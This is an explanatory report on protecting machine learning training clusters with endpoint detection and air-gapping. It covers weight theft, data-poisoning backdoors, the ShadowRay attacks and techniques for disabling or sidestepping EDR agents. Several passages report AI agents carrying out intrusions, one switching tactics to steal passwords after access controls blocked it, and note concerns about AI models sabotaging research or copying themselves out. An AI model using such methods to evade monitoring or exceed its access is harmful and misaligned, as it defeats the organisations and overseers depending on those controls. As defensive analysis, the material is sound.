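# Endpoint Detection and Air-Gapping as Protection for Machine Learning Training Environments

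## What is a training environment, and what can an attacker gain there?

A training environment is everything an organisation uses to train a machine learning model, including the machines, storage, software, data and accounts of the people who work on it. Training produces the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns from the data. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Organisations guard these environments partly with endpoint detection, software on each computer that looks for signs of an intruder, and partly with air-gapping, which keeps the computers off outside networks. How well these two measures work depends heavily on what the attacker wants and how the attack gets in.

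An endpoint is a single computer on a network, such as a laptop, a server or a machine used for training. The kernel is the core of a computer's operating system, and code running there can see and change almost everything on the machine. Administrator rights (called "root" on Linux) let a user install software, change settings and read other people's files, so intruders usually try to get them early. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on each endpoint that records activity, raises alerts, and can block a program or isolate the machine.

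An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. The glossary of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2020) specifies that the systems have no physical connection and no automated logical connection. A person can still carry a drive across the gap, and someone nearly always has to, because the isolated system needs data and software from outside.

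### One training run

Suppose an organisation trains a model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, using 1,000 machines and a corpus of one billion documents. One copy of the weights takes up 2 terabytes (10¹² × 2 bytes), which fits on an ordinary hard drive. These round figures are invented but realistic. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes training runs on up to 1,024 machines holding 4,096 graphics processors. Arcee AI's *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) covers a model with 400 billion weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) puts the storage needs of frontier models in the terabytes.

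Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) divide a large computing system into four zones in *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-223. The report covers supercomputers in general and lists model training among their uses.

Staff start the run by gathering the billion documents, largely from the public web, and bringing them in through the access zone, the part of the system that faces outside networks. This zone holds the login nodes, where researchers and administrators sign in, and the data transfer nodes, which move files in and out. Transfer nodes often have no conventional firewall in the path, because a firewall slows large transfers. The documents then go to the storage zone, on a file system that all the training machines can read at once.

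The environment also includes the training program's code, which depends on many layers of software written and maintained by other people, including maths libraries, communication libraries, compilers and drivers. Guo and colleagues mention one data-mining application with 150 such dependencies. The management zone controls the installation of system software across the whole cluster and stores the operating system images that the machines start from. This lets administrators update 1,000 machines from one place, but it gives an intruder who reaches that place the same ability.

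The management zone also runs the scheduler, a program such as Slurm or Kubernetes that accepts jobs and assigns them to machines. The scheduler sends the training job to the 1,000 machines in the computing zone, usually called nodes. Each node processes a share of the data on its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. A fast internal network connects the nodes so that they can combine their results and update the weights together.

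The job periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, to the storage zone. Machines break often, and after each failure the job restarts from the last checkpoint. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of training runs, cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected failures in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors, or about one every three hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a 63-node production cluster, also treats frequent hardware failure as a basic property of training at large scale.

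A checkpoint used to restart training contains the optimizer state (working values that the training algorithm keeps alongside the weights) and the random number generator seeds as well as the weights, so it is larger than the weights alone. A thief needs only the weights unless they plan to continue the training. For simplicity, the example checkpoint holds only the weights and is 2 terabytes.

The zones are less isolated from one another than they appear on the map. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on configuration, root access on one compute node may give an attacker root access on every system in the cluster. File permissions have a similar weakness. On most such file systems, the nodes that mount the storage enforce the permissions, so an attacker who mounts it on their own machine gets complete control of the files.

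Training environments can also be open to outside networks. In the NIST map, only the access zone connects directly to outside networks, though relays may let users inside reach the internet. Real systems can be more open than this. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports experiments on three supercomputers whose compute nodes could all send traffic out: directly on Snellius in the Netherlands, through address translation on LUMI in Finland, and through a web proxy on Frontier in the United States. These are shared research machines and may be more open than a company's private cluster. Still, cutting such a system off from outside networks would change how people use it every day.

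### What the attacker wants

Of an attacker's possible aims, stealing the weights has received the most attention. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). A thief pays only the running cost. The thief also escapes the developer's controls: Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, points out that whoever holds stolen weights can remove the safety training. The owner cannot get the weights back. RAND counts at least one past irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

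A second aim is to alter the model, for example by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The developer tests the trained model without the trigger, finds nothing wrong and puts it into service. The attacker can do this by tampering with the training data, the weights or the code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), another NIST publication, mentions the random number generator and third-party libraries as possible targets in the code.

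An attacker may instead want to stop the training, which they could do by deleting checkpoints, corrupting the storage or repeatedly crashing the job. Backups offer less protection than one might expect, because supercomputers hold so much data that operators often leave users to back up their own. Thiergart argues that the incentive for sabotage grows when rival developers are almost level, particularly once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, since a delay of weeks could then be decisive. She adds that covert sabotage with a gradual effect might be very hard to detect. That seems right given the failure rates above, since a few extra crashes would not stand out on a cluster that loses a part every three hours.

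Security specialists call the three properties at stake confidentiality, integrity and availability. A control can protect one of them and be useless for another. For example, a cap on outgoing data makes it harder to steal 2 terabytes of weights but doesn't stop an attacker from deleting a checkpoint.

### How the attack gets in

A remote intruder typically gets in with a stolen password or an unpatched flaw in a program, then moves from one machine to the next, a process called lateral movement. In the illustrative environment, the intruder might go from a researcher's laptop to a login node, then to the management zone, and then to any of the 1,000 machines.

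An attacker can avoid breaking in by tampering with a library, a driver or a container (a bundle of an application and its dependencies) before the organisation installs it. Guo and colleagues note that containers in particular can hide software, and that some auditing tools cannot inspect their contents.

Poisoned data also arrives in the ordinary course of work. The attacker plants documents where the developer is likely to collect them, and the developer then trains the model on them. The purpose is usually to alter the model, though enough bad data could also ruin it. Poisoning might also help an attacker steal research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes poisoned data among the ways of getting them out of a developer.

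Finally, some threats come from people who already have access, such as an employee with a grievance, a contractor under pressure or a careless administrator. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much else, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) extends the category to AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out.

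A real attack may combine several of these. For example, an insider can plug in a drive carrying tampered software that gives a remote intruder access. RAND lists 38 methods, in nine categories, just for stealing weights, and stresses that strong defenses against one category do not make up for weak defenses against another.

### Two meanings of "adversarial attack"

Network defenders use "adversarial attack" to mean a break-in, while machine learning researchers use it to mean an attack that exploits how a model learns from data, which may not involve a break-in. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on learning and explicitly leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity. RAND made roughly the opposite choice, covering break-ins and other ways of getting the weights but not data poisoning. Both largely leave out intruders who break in only to sabotage a training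 run.

Suppose an attacker wants the illustrative model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. The attacker could steal an administrator's password, log in and edit the training files. Doing so leaves traces that EDR is designed to record, such as an unusual login, an unfamiliar process or a changed file. An air gap would also remove the network path the attacker needed.

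The other way is to publish web pages and wait for the developer's crawler to collect them. The developer's staff then bring the pages into the environment with the rest of the billion documents, using an approved drive if the environment is air-gapped. The training program reads them as it would any other document. EDR has no intrusion to detect because no intruder has touched any of the 1,000 machines.

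Whether endpoint detection and isolation protect training from "adversarial attacks" depends on the type of attack. They are the right kind of tool against break-ins, though how well they work is still in question. They are mostly unsuited to catching poisoned data from outside, because the poisoning happens beyond the systems they protect.

Some attacks share features of both intrusion and data poisoning. An intruder who is already in the storage zone can poison the corpus directly, and stopping the intruder stops that poisoning. Tampered software enters with the organisation's approval, as poisoned data does, but once it runs it may behave like an intruder, and EDR then has some chance of detecting it.

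### RAND's five security levels

How good a defence needs to be depends on who is attacking. RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and defined each by the attacker that a system at that level should withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the attacker definitions, which come down to people, time and money:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
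| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers attacking at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have fewer resources but more access |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million |
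| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but is less confident about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. It suggests security measures for each level, including everything from the levels below. Commercial endpoint security products are on the list from SL1, while a completely isolated network for storing the weights is added only at SL5. RAND therefore still recommends endpoint tools for defending against a state, but it plainly did not expect them to stop one on their own.

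RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The levels also cover only theft. RAND excluded the model's integrity and availability, so a high level does not guarantee that the training data is clean or that a run will finish. To secure such systems more broadly, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) have since adapted 60 of NIST's general security controls to high-performance computing, including AI training.

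Developers do not publish their level on RAND's scale. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind.

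## How does endpoint detection work, and how much of a training cluster does it cover?

Suppose an intruder steals a researcher's password, signs in to a login node of the illustrative 1,000-machine cluster, and downloads and runs a small program. A program can't start until the kernel gives it memory and processor time, so software that hooks into the kernel can record every program start.

An EDR product runs a program called an agent on each machine. *EDR Internals for macOS and Linux*, a study of several popular agents by the security-testing firm Outflank, describes an agent as a collection of sensors, each gathering events from one or more sources. When the intruder's program starts, a sensor typically records its name and location, the account that ran it, the time, and the program that launched it. The agent puts this information into a standard format and sends it to a central log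 service.

The agent collects these records, called telemetry, whether or not anything looks wrong. Nearly all agents collect four kinds: login attempts, programs starting and stopping, file access and changes, and network traffic.

The product then scores the events, partly on the machine and partly in a central service. That service often runs in the vendor's cloud, which an air-gapped machine can't reach. Some of the scoring uses hand-written rules. A rule might raise an alert when a program in a temporary folder contacts an address that no other machine in the organisation has contacted. Products also use classifiers, which are statistical models trained on past attacks and normal activity. A classifier scores each new event or file, and the product raises an alert if the score is above some threshold.

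One new program on a login node probably wouldn't trigger either method, since researchers start programs all day. A login from an unfamiliar country, followed by a download and then an attempt to read the file of stored passwords, is stronger evidence of an attack. The central service can connect these events even when they happen on different machines.

The alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the staff who read alerts and decide how to respond. An analyst looks through the surrounding telemetry and may kill the program, lock the account or cut the node off from the network. An automatic rule can take the same steps, which matters because analysts sometimes reach an alert too late or never open it.

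### The sensors

Windows and Linux agents both rely heavily on sensors inside the kernel. The main ones are:

| System | Sensor | What it sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windows | Kernel callbacks, functions that the kernel runs when certain events happen | Programs starting and ending, code loading into memory, changes to system settings |
| Windows | File system filter drivers | Files opening, changing and disappearing |
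| Windows | Event Tracing for Windows (ETW), a built-in logging system | Events that Windows and its applications choose to publish, such as scripts running |
| Linux | Tracepoints, fixed places in the kernel where a sensor can attach | Programs starting and ending, and many requests from programs to the kernel |
| Linux | Kernel probes, which attach to most kernel functions | File operations and network connections in more detail |
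| Linux | Login functions and login record files | Successful and failed logins |

Training clusters generally run Linux. Endpoint agents on Linux used to need a kernel module, which is code with the kernel's full powers, so a bug in the module could crash the machine. Newer agents use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe. The eBPF program records events and passes them to the rest of the agent, which runs outside the kernel like any other application. Older kernels don't support eBPF or lack some of its features, so many vendors maintain two or more versions of their Linux agent.

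Linux also has an older logging system, auditd, which could supply most of the same telemetry. It is slower, and only one program can subscribe to it at a time. None of the products that Outflank examined used it by default.

The Linux agents varied in what they recorded and how. All of them recorded programs starting, but only some appeared to record a running program making a copy of itself. Some attached to the functions that handle logins, while others read the login files. Two organisations that both have "EDR on every machine" may therefore have different telemetry, and the only way to know is to check what each product collects.

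### Recording, alerting and blocking

An EDR product can record an event without raising an alert, and it can raise an alert without stopping anything. People often fail to distinguish between recording, alerting and blocking when they say that a tool "detected" an attack.

Apple's system for security software separates detecting an action from preventing it. An agent on a Mac can subscribe to "notify" events, where macOS reports an action after it has happened, or "auth" events, where macOS waits for the agent's permission before allowing the action. Only an auth event lets the agent block the action, but the agent must decide within moments, usually from a single event with little context. A notify event leaves more time to gather evidence, but also gives an intruder more time to act.

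Recording is the cheapest of the three and causes the fewest visible errors. It lets investigators reconstruct what happened, possibly months later. Alerting takes staff time because someone has to read the alerts. Only blocking protects the weights without human action, but mistaken blocks stop legitimate work.

Wrongly killing a legitimate program does much more harm on a training cluster than in an office. Suppose a blocking rule does this about once in three years on any one machine. A laptop user would hardly notice. Across 1,000 nodes, the same rule misfires about once a day, and each misfire may stop the whole training job and send it back to the last checkpoint. If the job saves a checkpoint every hour, the average loss is half an hour on 1,000 machines, or 500 machine-hours. An operator would therefore be tempted to leave the agent in recording mode, or to leave it off the compute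 nodes altogether.

### Monitoring on compute nodes

A cluster's access zone is fairly easy to cover. Its login nodes work much like ordinary office servers, and NIST SP 800-223 (Guo et al., 2024) notes that general security tools are available for them. The computing zone is harder to cover because most operators put their resources into speed rather than security tools, and users may accept security only if it doesn't slow their work much. In a 1,000-node training run where the nodes combine their results after every step, a pause on one node can delay all the others.

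Many security products are also designed for stand-alone devices. Forensic tools, for example, preserve the contents of a disk and memory. An investigator can reasonably install one on a single suspicious server, but Guo and colleagues consider it unreasonable to install one on every compute and storage node. Some tools may not work at all on nodes that keep their files on remote storage. Security teams then write their own substitutes, which can introduce new vulnerabilities.

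Malware scanning is difficult on a training cluster because there is so much storage to scan. A cluster can easily hold a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) or more, and most scanners are designed for a single machine. At one gigabyte per second, reading a petabyte once would take more than eleven days, and the scan would compete with the training job for the same storage throughout. The 2024 report suggests scanning files as users write them, followed by batch scans when users read them.

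The general rule for federal systems, which CSF Tools' *SI-3* reproduces, calls for periodic scans of the system and real-time scans of files that arrive from outside. In *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, the public draft of NIST SP 800-234, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) adapt this rule for supercomputers. They call real-time scanning of running programs the most effective approach and say that periodic scans of large file systems are often infeasible. Operators may relax the rule in particular zones if it hurts performance or puts the system's mission at risk. The draft relies partly on the laptops and workstations that people use to reach the cluster, which must have malware protection so that data is scanned before it arrives.

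Network monitoring has a similar difficulty, because the large data flows in and out of the access zone can overwhelm standard tools. One suggestion in the draft is to inspect a copy of the traffic while the original passes through. This avoids slowing the traffic, but it can't block threats, because the original data has already gone through by the time the inspection finds something.

The draft also ranks the zones by logging priority: management, access, storage, then computing. Putting the computing zone last makes sense because a job running on 1,000 nodes can log the same event 1,000 times, which can overflow the logging system, and nodes without disks have nowhere to keep their logs if the central service fails. But Guo and colleagues warn against cutting back on records of administrator actions, which may be riskier to lose than other logs.

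Still, giving the computing zone the lowest logging priority is awkward for protecting a model. The weights sit in that zone's memory throughout the run, and an attacker could use it to enter all the other zones, because root access on one compute node can carry over to the rest of the cluster.

The draft allows a similar shortcut for vulnerability scanning. Where nodes are identical, the operator can scan one of them, or one copy of the system image if the nodes have no disks. This works for finding unpatched software, which all the nodes share, but it won't find an intruder who is running code in memory on one node, because that code isn't in the image.

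Guo and colleagues published the final version in May 2026. Like the draft, it starts from NIST's baseline controls for moderate-impact systems. It describes its guidance as "performance-conscious", and operators can add to it where they need more.

Some universities have written these compromises into their rules. Texas A&M University exempts compute nodes from security agents if the access nodes have agents and are the only way in. UC San Diego's *SPS Policy on Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) and Vulnerability Assessment Scanning*, which covers one part of the university, lets researchers apply for an exemption by describing the effect on performance, reliability or compliance. Exempt systems still need alternative protections such as segmentation, manual threat monitoring and a yearly review. Purdue University's *High Performance Computing (HPC) Security (S-33)* requires staff to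 collect and review logs from login nodes, schedulers and management interfaces, but does not list compute nodes.

The Texas A&M rule makes sense if a monitored login node is "the only way in", because the agent there then has a chance to detect an intruder. But that condition is demanding. Compute nodes on all three research supercomputers described earlier could send traffic out, and a program on a node can use an outgoing connection to fetch commands. Tampered software also passes through the access zone as an ordinary file and does nothing suspicious until it runs on a compute node, where the rule doesn't require an agent.

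A company's cluster may be easier to monitor than a university's. NIST is writing its draft overlay largely for shared machines, whose users bring, write and compile their own programs. NIST acknowledges that a list of permitted software may be impractical on such machines because it would need constant updating. A developer that gives 1,000 nodes to one training run for two months knows roughly what should be running on them, so it could keep a short list of permitted programs and treat anything else as suspicious. This is harder when the cluster also serves hundreds of researchers trying out new code.

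### What the sensors see poorly

Even an agent on every node misses much of the work. A kernel sensor can record that a program opened the graphics processor's driver, but it generally can't observe what the processor then calculates or what is in its memory. Training a model and mining cryptocurrency may therefore look much alike to the sensor.

Data can also move between nodes without producing the usual events. Training clusters use direct memory access, in which one machine reads or writes another's memory with little involvement from either operating system. These transfers may bypass the kernel, and Guo and colleagues point out that they then lose the kernel's protections. A sensor that relies on the kernel to detect transfers will also miss them. An agent can record an intruder saving the weights to a file, but may not record one copying them from memory to memory.

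On shared machines, a finished job can leave data in a node's memory and graphics processors, where the next user's job might read it. NIST recommends resetting the processors between jobs, which removes the data without anyone having to detect a theft.

Endpoint detection only partly covers containers. Programs in a container normally use the host machine's kernel, so a kernel sensor can record them starting, opening files and making connections. However, the sensor may record that Python started without showing the analyst whether that copy of Python came from a trustworthy supplier. Specialised tools can check a container's contents, and careful configuration limits the files and networks its programs can reach.

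A harmful job submitted through the proper channel is the hardest activity to judge. EDR rules often flag a service that accepts code over the network and runs it, but every node in a training cluster normally does this.

### The ShadowRay attacks

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs across many machines, and developers use it to train and run AI models. Its job interface accepts a program and runs it on the cluster. In late 2023, security researchers disclosed five vulnerabilities in Ray. Its maintainer, Anyscale, fixed four and disputed the fifth. The disputed one was that the job interface didn't check who was submitting a job. Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run code and that operators should keep it inside a controlled network.

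Oligo Security's March 2024 report *ShadowRay* describes attacks, found by the company's researchers, that compromised thousands of Ray servers exposed to the open internet. Attackers had controlled some of them for at least seven months. The researchers found cryptocurrency miners and hidden connections that let the attackers run further commands. The servers also exposed database passwords, cloud credentials and private keys. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors in its own *ShadowRay* entry.

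Many vulnerability scanners ignored the flaw because Anyscale disputed it. The researchers submitted one of the attackers' scripts to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, and none of the 59 engines flagged it.

A second wave of attacks was under way in November 2025. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, also written for Oligo, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand. Only some of these were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, and some were honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers). The attackers submitted jobs through the open interface and then used Ray's own scheduler to run their code on every node. This looks like a job starting, whereas spreading to 1,000 machines on an office network would take 1,000 remote logins or something similarly conspicuous.

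They also disguised their programs as ordinary system services and kept processor use below the maximum. On one machine, the miner occupied 23.9 gigabytes of graphics memory while Ray's dashboard showed 0% use, because the miner was not part of the work Ray was tracking. An operator who compared the dashboard with the graphics driver's figures should have seen the mismatch.

One compromised cluster had more than 1,000 nodes, about the size of the illustrative cluster, and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another system, the attackers could reach a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz show that models were within reach, but they do not show that anyone took them. The attackers they describe mainly wanted computing power.

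Oligo's reports are not enough to conclude that EDR fails against this kind of attack. They don't establish how many of the clusters had EDR agents, and Oligo sells a competing kind of security product. The antivirus results are also limited evidence about EDR, because VirusTotal mostly judges a file by itself, whereas an EDR agent also records what the file does when it runs. In the second wave, 28 of 65 engines flagged the mining program, and the attackers left many other signs, including new scheduled tasks and connections to known mining services. A well-configured agent would have had a fair chance of catching them.

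A quieter attacker would be harder to catch. Suppose someone submits a job that copies the latest checkpoint to another location on the illustrative cluster's storage. Legitimate jobs do this routinely, so the agent could record every step correctly and still raise no alert, unless somebody had written a rule about which accounts may read that checkpoint.

Ray later added an optional password-like token in version 2.52.0. *Token Authentication* lists it as off by default, but documentation for the development version explains how to opt out, so the default may be changing. The maintainers still tell operators to keep clusters on a controlled network, and Ray does not isolate jobs in the same cluster from one another. The token therefore helps keep strangers out but does little to stop someone who has stolen a researcher's account.

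On 17 August 2026, CISA added another Ray flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and gave federal agencies three days to patch the software or stop running it, as The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reported. The flaw affected versions before 2.52.0, and installations of Ray can be hard to find. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) points out that people often install Ray as a Python package, so it may not appear where a security team looks for ordinary business applications.

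### The cost of a privileged agent

An endpoint detection agent needs deep access to see and stop what other programs do. Most Windows security products have gotten this access by running partly in the kernel, as Petri's *Windows 11 25H2* explains. Kernel code that fails can crash the whole machine, whereas an ordinary program's failure usually closes only that program.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) attributes the crash to improper testing. The update took down 8.5 million Windows PCs and servers, according to Techyes' *Microsoft windows resiliency initiative crowdstrike incident* (2024), and Geller puts the damage in the billions of dollars. No attacker was involved. The security software itself caused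 a loss of availability, one of the failures organisations had installed it to prevent.

Microsoft responded in November 2024 with a plan to make Windows recover more easily and to change how security vendors work. Vendors in its partner programme are to release updates to one group of machines at a time, watching for problems before continuing. Microsoft also promised to give vendors a way to build security products that run outside the kernel.

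Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a July 2025 private preview of that platform for a set of partner vendors. Their products would run in user mode, the restricted mode that ordinary applications use, so a fault should do less damage and be easier to recover from. Apple had already gone further by phasing out kernel extensions from 2019, and Mac agents can now collect events entirely from user mode. On Linux, eBPF keeps some of the agent's code in the kernel but reduces the risk that a bug will crash the kernel.

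These changes make agents safer to install, but the nodes in a training cluster are nearly identical, so an update that crashes one will probably crash the rest. An operator can limit the damage by updating ten of the 1,000 nodes first and waiting a day, though the other 990 run older software in the meantime. The agent's update channel needs as much protection as the management zone, because it can deliver a malicious update to every node as easily as a faulty one.

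## Why can an intruder who has been noticed still do harm?

When the EDR agent on a login node raises an alert about an intruder, the intruder stays on the network until someone reads the alert, believes it and acts on it. By then the intruder may have copied an administrator's password or moved to a device that has no agent, and isolating the login node will not undo either.

An intruder who has been detected can still do harm for five reasons. The alert may be one of a thousand, and people respond more slowly than intruders move. The detection agent depends on the machine it monitors, other devices on the network may have no agent at all, and some harm continues after the intruder has gone.

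### Too many alerts

Suppose each of the 1,000 machines in the illustrative cluster produces a million events a day, and the detection rules wrongly flag one event in a million. Analysts then receive 1,000 false alerts a day from a billion events. If an intruder sets off five true alerts in one day, about 0.5% of that day's 1,005 alerts are real.

Checking every alert at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Stricter rules would reduce the number of alerts but also miss more real activity. If they cut the false alerts to 100 a day and lost two of the five true ones, 3 of the remaining 103 alerts would be real. Staff would have far less work, but about 97% of it would still be spent on false alerts.

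The analysts don't need to find all five real alerts. If they have time to open 200 of the 1,005 alerts, chosen at random, they have about a two in three chance of opening at least one of the five. They still have to recognise it, and an analyst who has just closed 150 false alerts is probably inclined to close the next one too.

The best response is to combine alerts instead of reading them one at a time. False alerts average one per machine per day. If they occur independently, one of the 1,000 machines will have three in the same hour by chance only about once every three or four days. An intruder busy on one node could easily set off three in an hour. But false alerts on a training cluster are not independent, because a new version of the training program can trip the same rule on every node at once. A patient intruder can also avoid setting off several alerts in an hour by spreading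 the work over several days.

Security companies do this kind of filtering on a huge scale. CrowdStrike's threat hunters start from more than 14 million leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. That is roughly one for every 140,000 leads. Filtering can make the work manageable, but this ratio doesn't measure how many real intrusions were among the discarded leads. CrowdStrike (2026) warns that attackers are exploiting trusted users and tools to blend in with legitimate activity, which makes the sorting harder.

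Language models can do some of the work of detecting intruders. Hugging Face, which hosts machine learning models and datasets, credits a system that uses one with revealing an intrusion in July 2026 by connecting several signals that pointed to a compromise (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). By then the intruder had moved into several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend.

### People respond more slowly than intruders move

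Copying a credential, such as a password or an access token, takes seconds. An analyst needs minutes to read and check an alert, and may need hours to work out which machines to isolate.

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to a second. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025, with the fastest case at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data began leaving the network within four minutes of the break-in. The average in the company's 2018 report was 1 hour 58 minutes, according to *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026).

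Palo Alto Networks (2026), another security company, found that the time from break-in to data theft had fallen to 72 minutes in the fastest attacks. According to SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate*, those were the fastest quarter of intrusions, and the figure a year earlier was 285 minutes.

Criminal intrusions often involve two groups, one that breaks in and another that takes over to steal data or deploy ransomware (software that encrypts the victim's files for payment). *M-Trends 2026*, an annual summary from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the median time between break-in and hand-over was 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022 (Kutscher, 2026). The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher therefore advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. This advice is sensible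 but hard to follow for a team that gets 1,000 alerts a day.

AI is not responsible for all of this. Breakout time had already fallen to 48 minutes in CrowdStrike's 2025 report, and Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. Most successful intrusions that year still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

The evidence from 2026 is stronger. A CrowdStrike executive told Columbus that a human attacker issues dozens of commands an hour, while an AI agent (a model that chooses and runs commands by itself) issues about 1,500. Before the second half of 2026 was over, CrowdStrike had also recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents as in the first half. In July, an AI agent completed an attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds.

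*Microsoft* (Coker, 2026), an article on that company's annual defence report, describes a similar change across the later stages of an attack. With AI, finding credentials, moving between machines and taking data now takes minutes instead of days, although the methods are not new. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a case in which AI agents did weeks of intrusion work in less than a day.

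In one of CrowdStrike's cases, access controls blocked an AI agent inside an Argentine healthcare organisation. The agent switched tactics 29 seconds later, and 17 minutes after that it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the organisation's accounts. An analyst who saw the first block and went to find a colleague might have returned too late to stop the theft.

Fewer figures are published on how quickly defenders respond. In September 2026, attackers broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit, and AI agents carried out most of the attack. The institute detected the intrusion in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to begin responding, and needed another nine hours to contain the attack. At 1,500 commands an hour, an AI agent could issue about 475 commands in those 19 minutes and 28,500 in the 19 hours. A company with paid staff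 on duty should respond much faster than volunteers who had to assemble in person, but it would need to be many times faster to keep up with the agent.

The Hugging Face intrusion took place in a setting closer to a training environment. An AI agent system ran that attack too, and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* records that it gained administrator rights across several clusters in under 13 hours. The agents were later found to be OpenAI's. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

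Most of these speed figures come from companies that sell defences, and largely describe criminals in ordinary business networks. A state that wants a model's weights may be willing to work slowly. Kutscher reports that espionage intrusions went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for intrusions of all kinds. An intruder who has had four months to collect passwords doesn't need to act quickly in the first minutes after an alert.

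Automatic isolation is the best response to fast attacks. Microsoft's (2025) defence report includes a ransomware attack that was stopped in under two minutes. Two minutes is well under the 29-minute average breakout time, but it would have been too slow for the 27-second case, and it is long enough to copy a password.

### The agent depends on the machine it monitors

An endpoint agent relies on the machine's operating system to collect events, keep running and send reports. An intruder with ordinary user rights can't interfere much with any of that, but one with administrator rights may be able to stop the agent or cut its connection to the central service. An intruder with code in the kernel may also be able to hide events from the sensors or falsify the reports. This is worse for the defender than a stopped agent, because the central console continues to show a healthy machine.

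The usual defence against an intruder who tries to disable the agent is tamper protection. Many products use kernel drivers to keep the agent running even if someone with administrator rights tries to stop it. *EvilEDR* (Alachkar, Gaastra and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) describes disabling an agent as both complex and likely to raise alerts. Tamper protection works well against an intruder with administrator rights, but it is much weaker against one whose code is already in the kernel, where the protection itself runs. On Linux, an intruder with root access can load code into the kernel unless the operator has restricted this. Only hardware that does not rely on the machine's operating system avoids the problem altogether.

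Alachkar and colleagues also found that an attacker may not need to disable the agent. They installed a second EDR product on the same machine, under an account the attacker controls. Such a product gives the intruder a remote command console, file transfer and a detailed view of the machine. Other security tools tend to trust it because it is genuine software with a valid signature.

Tests of endpoint detection products from Microsoft, Elastic, Sophos and Trend Micro used each in turn as the organisation's tool and as the attacker's. The attacker's product ran undetected beside the organisation's. The attacker could also use that product's isolation feature to cut the machine off from the network, which stopped the organisation's agent from sending telemetry or receiving instructions. The method exploits no flaw in the software, so vendors have nothing to patch.

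Several facts make this result less alarming for a training cluster. The attacker needs administrator rights, or a user who can be tricked into installing the product, and the tests used Windows 11 machines, whereas training nodes generally run Linux. Alachkar and colleagues also showed that organisations can detect the attack by looking for the drivers and processes of security products they don't use. If someone checks for a second security product, it should be easy to spot on 1,000 nodes that all start from the same system image.

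### Devices without an agent

Endpoint detection can work as intended on one machine while the intruder continues from another. *Camera off* (2025), by the security firm S-RM, describes an attack by the ransomware group Akira. The attackers got in through a remote access service, stole data and moved to a Windows server. When they tried to place their ransomware there, the victim's EDR tool identified and quarantined the file before it could run.

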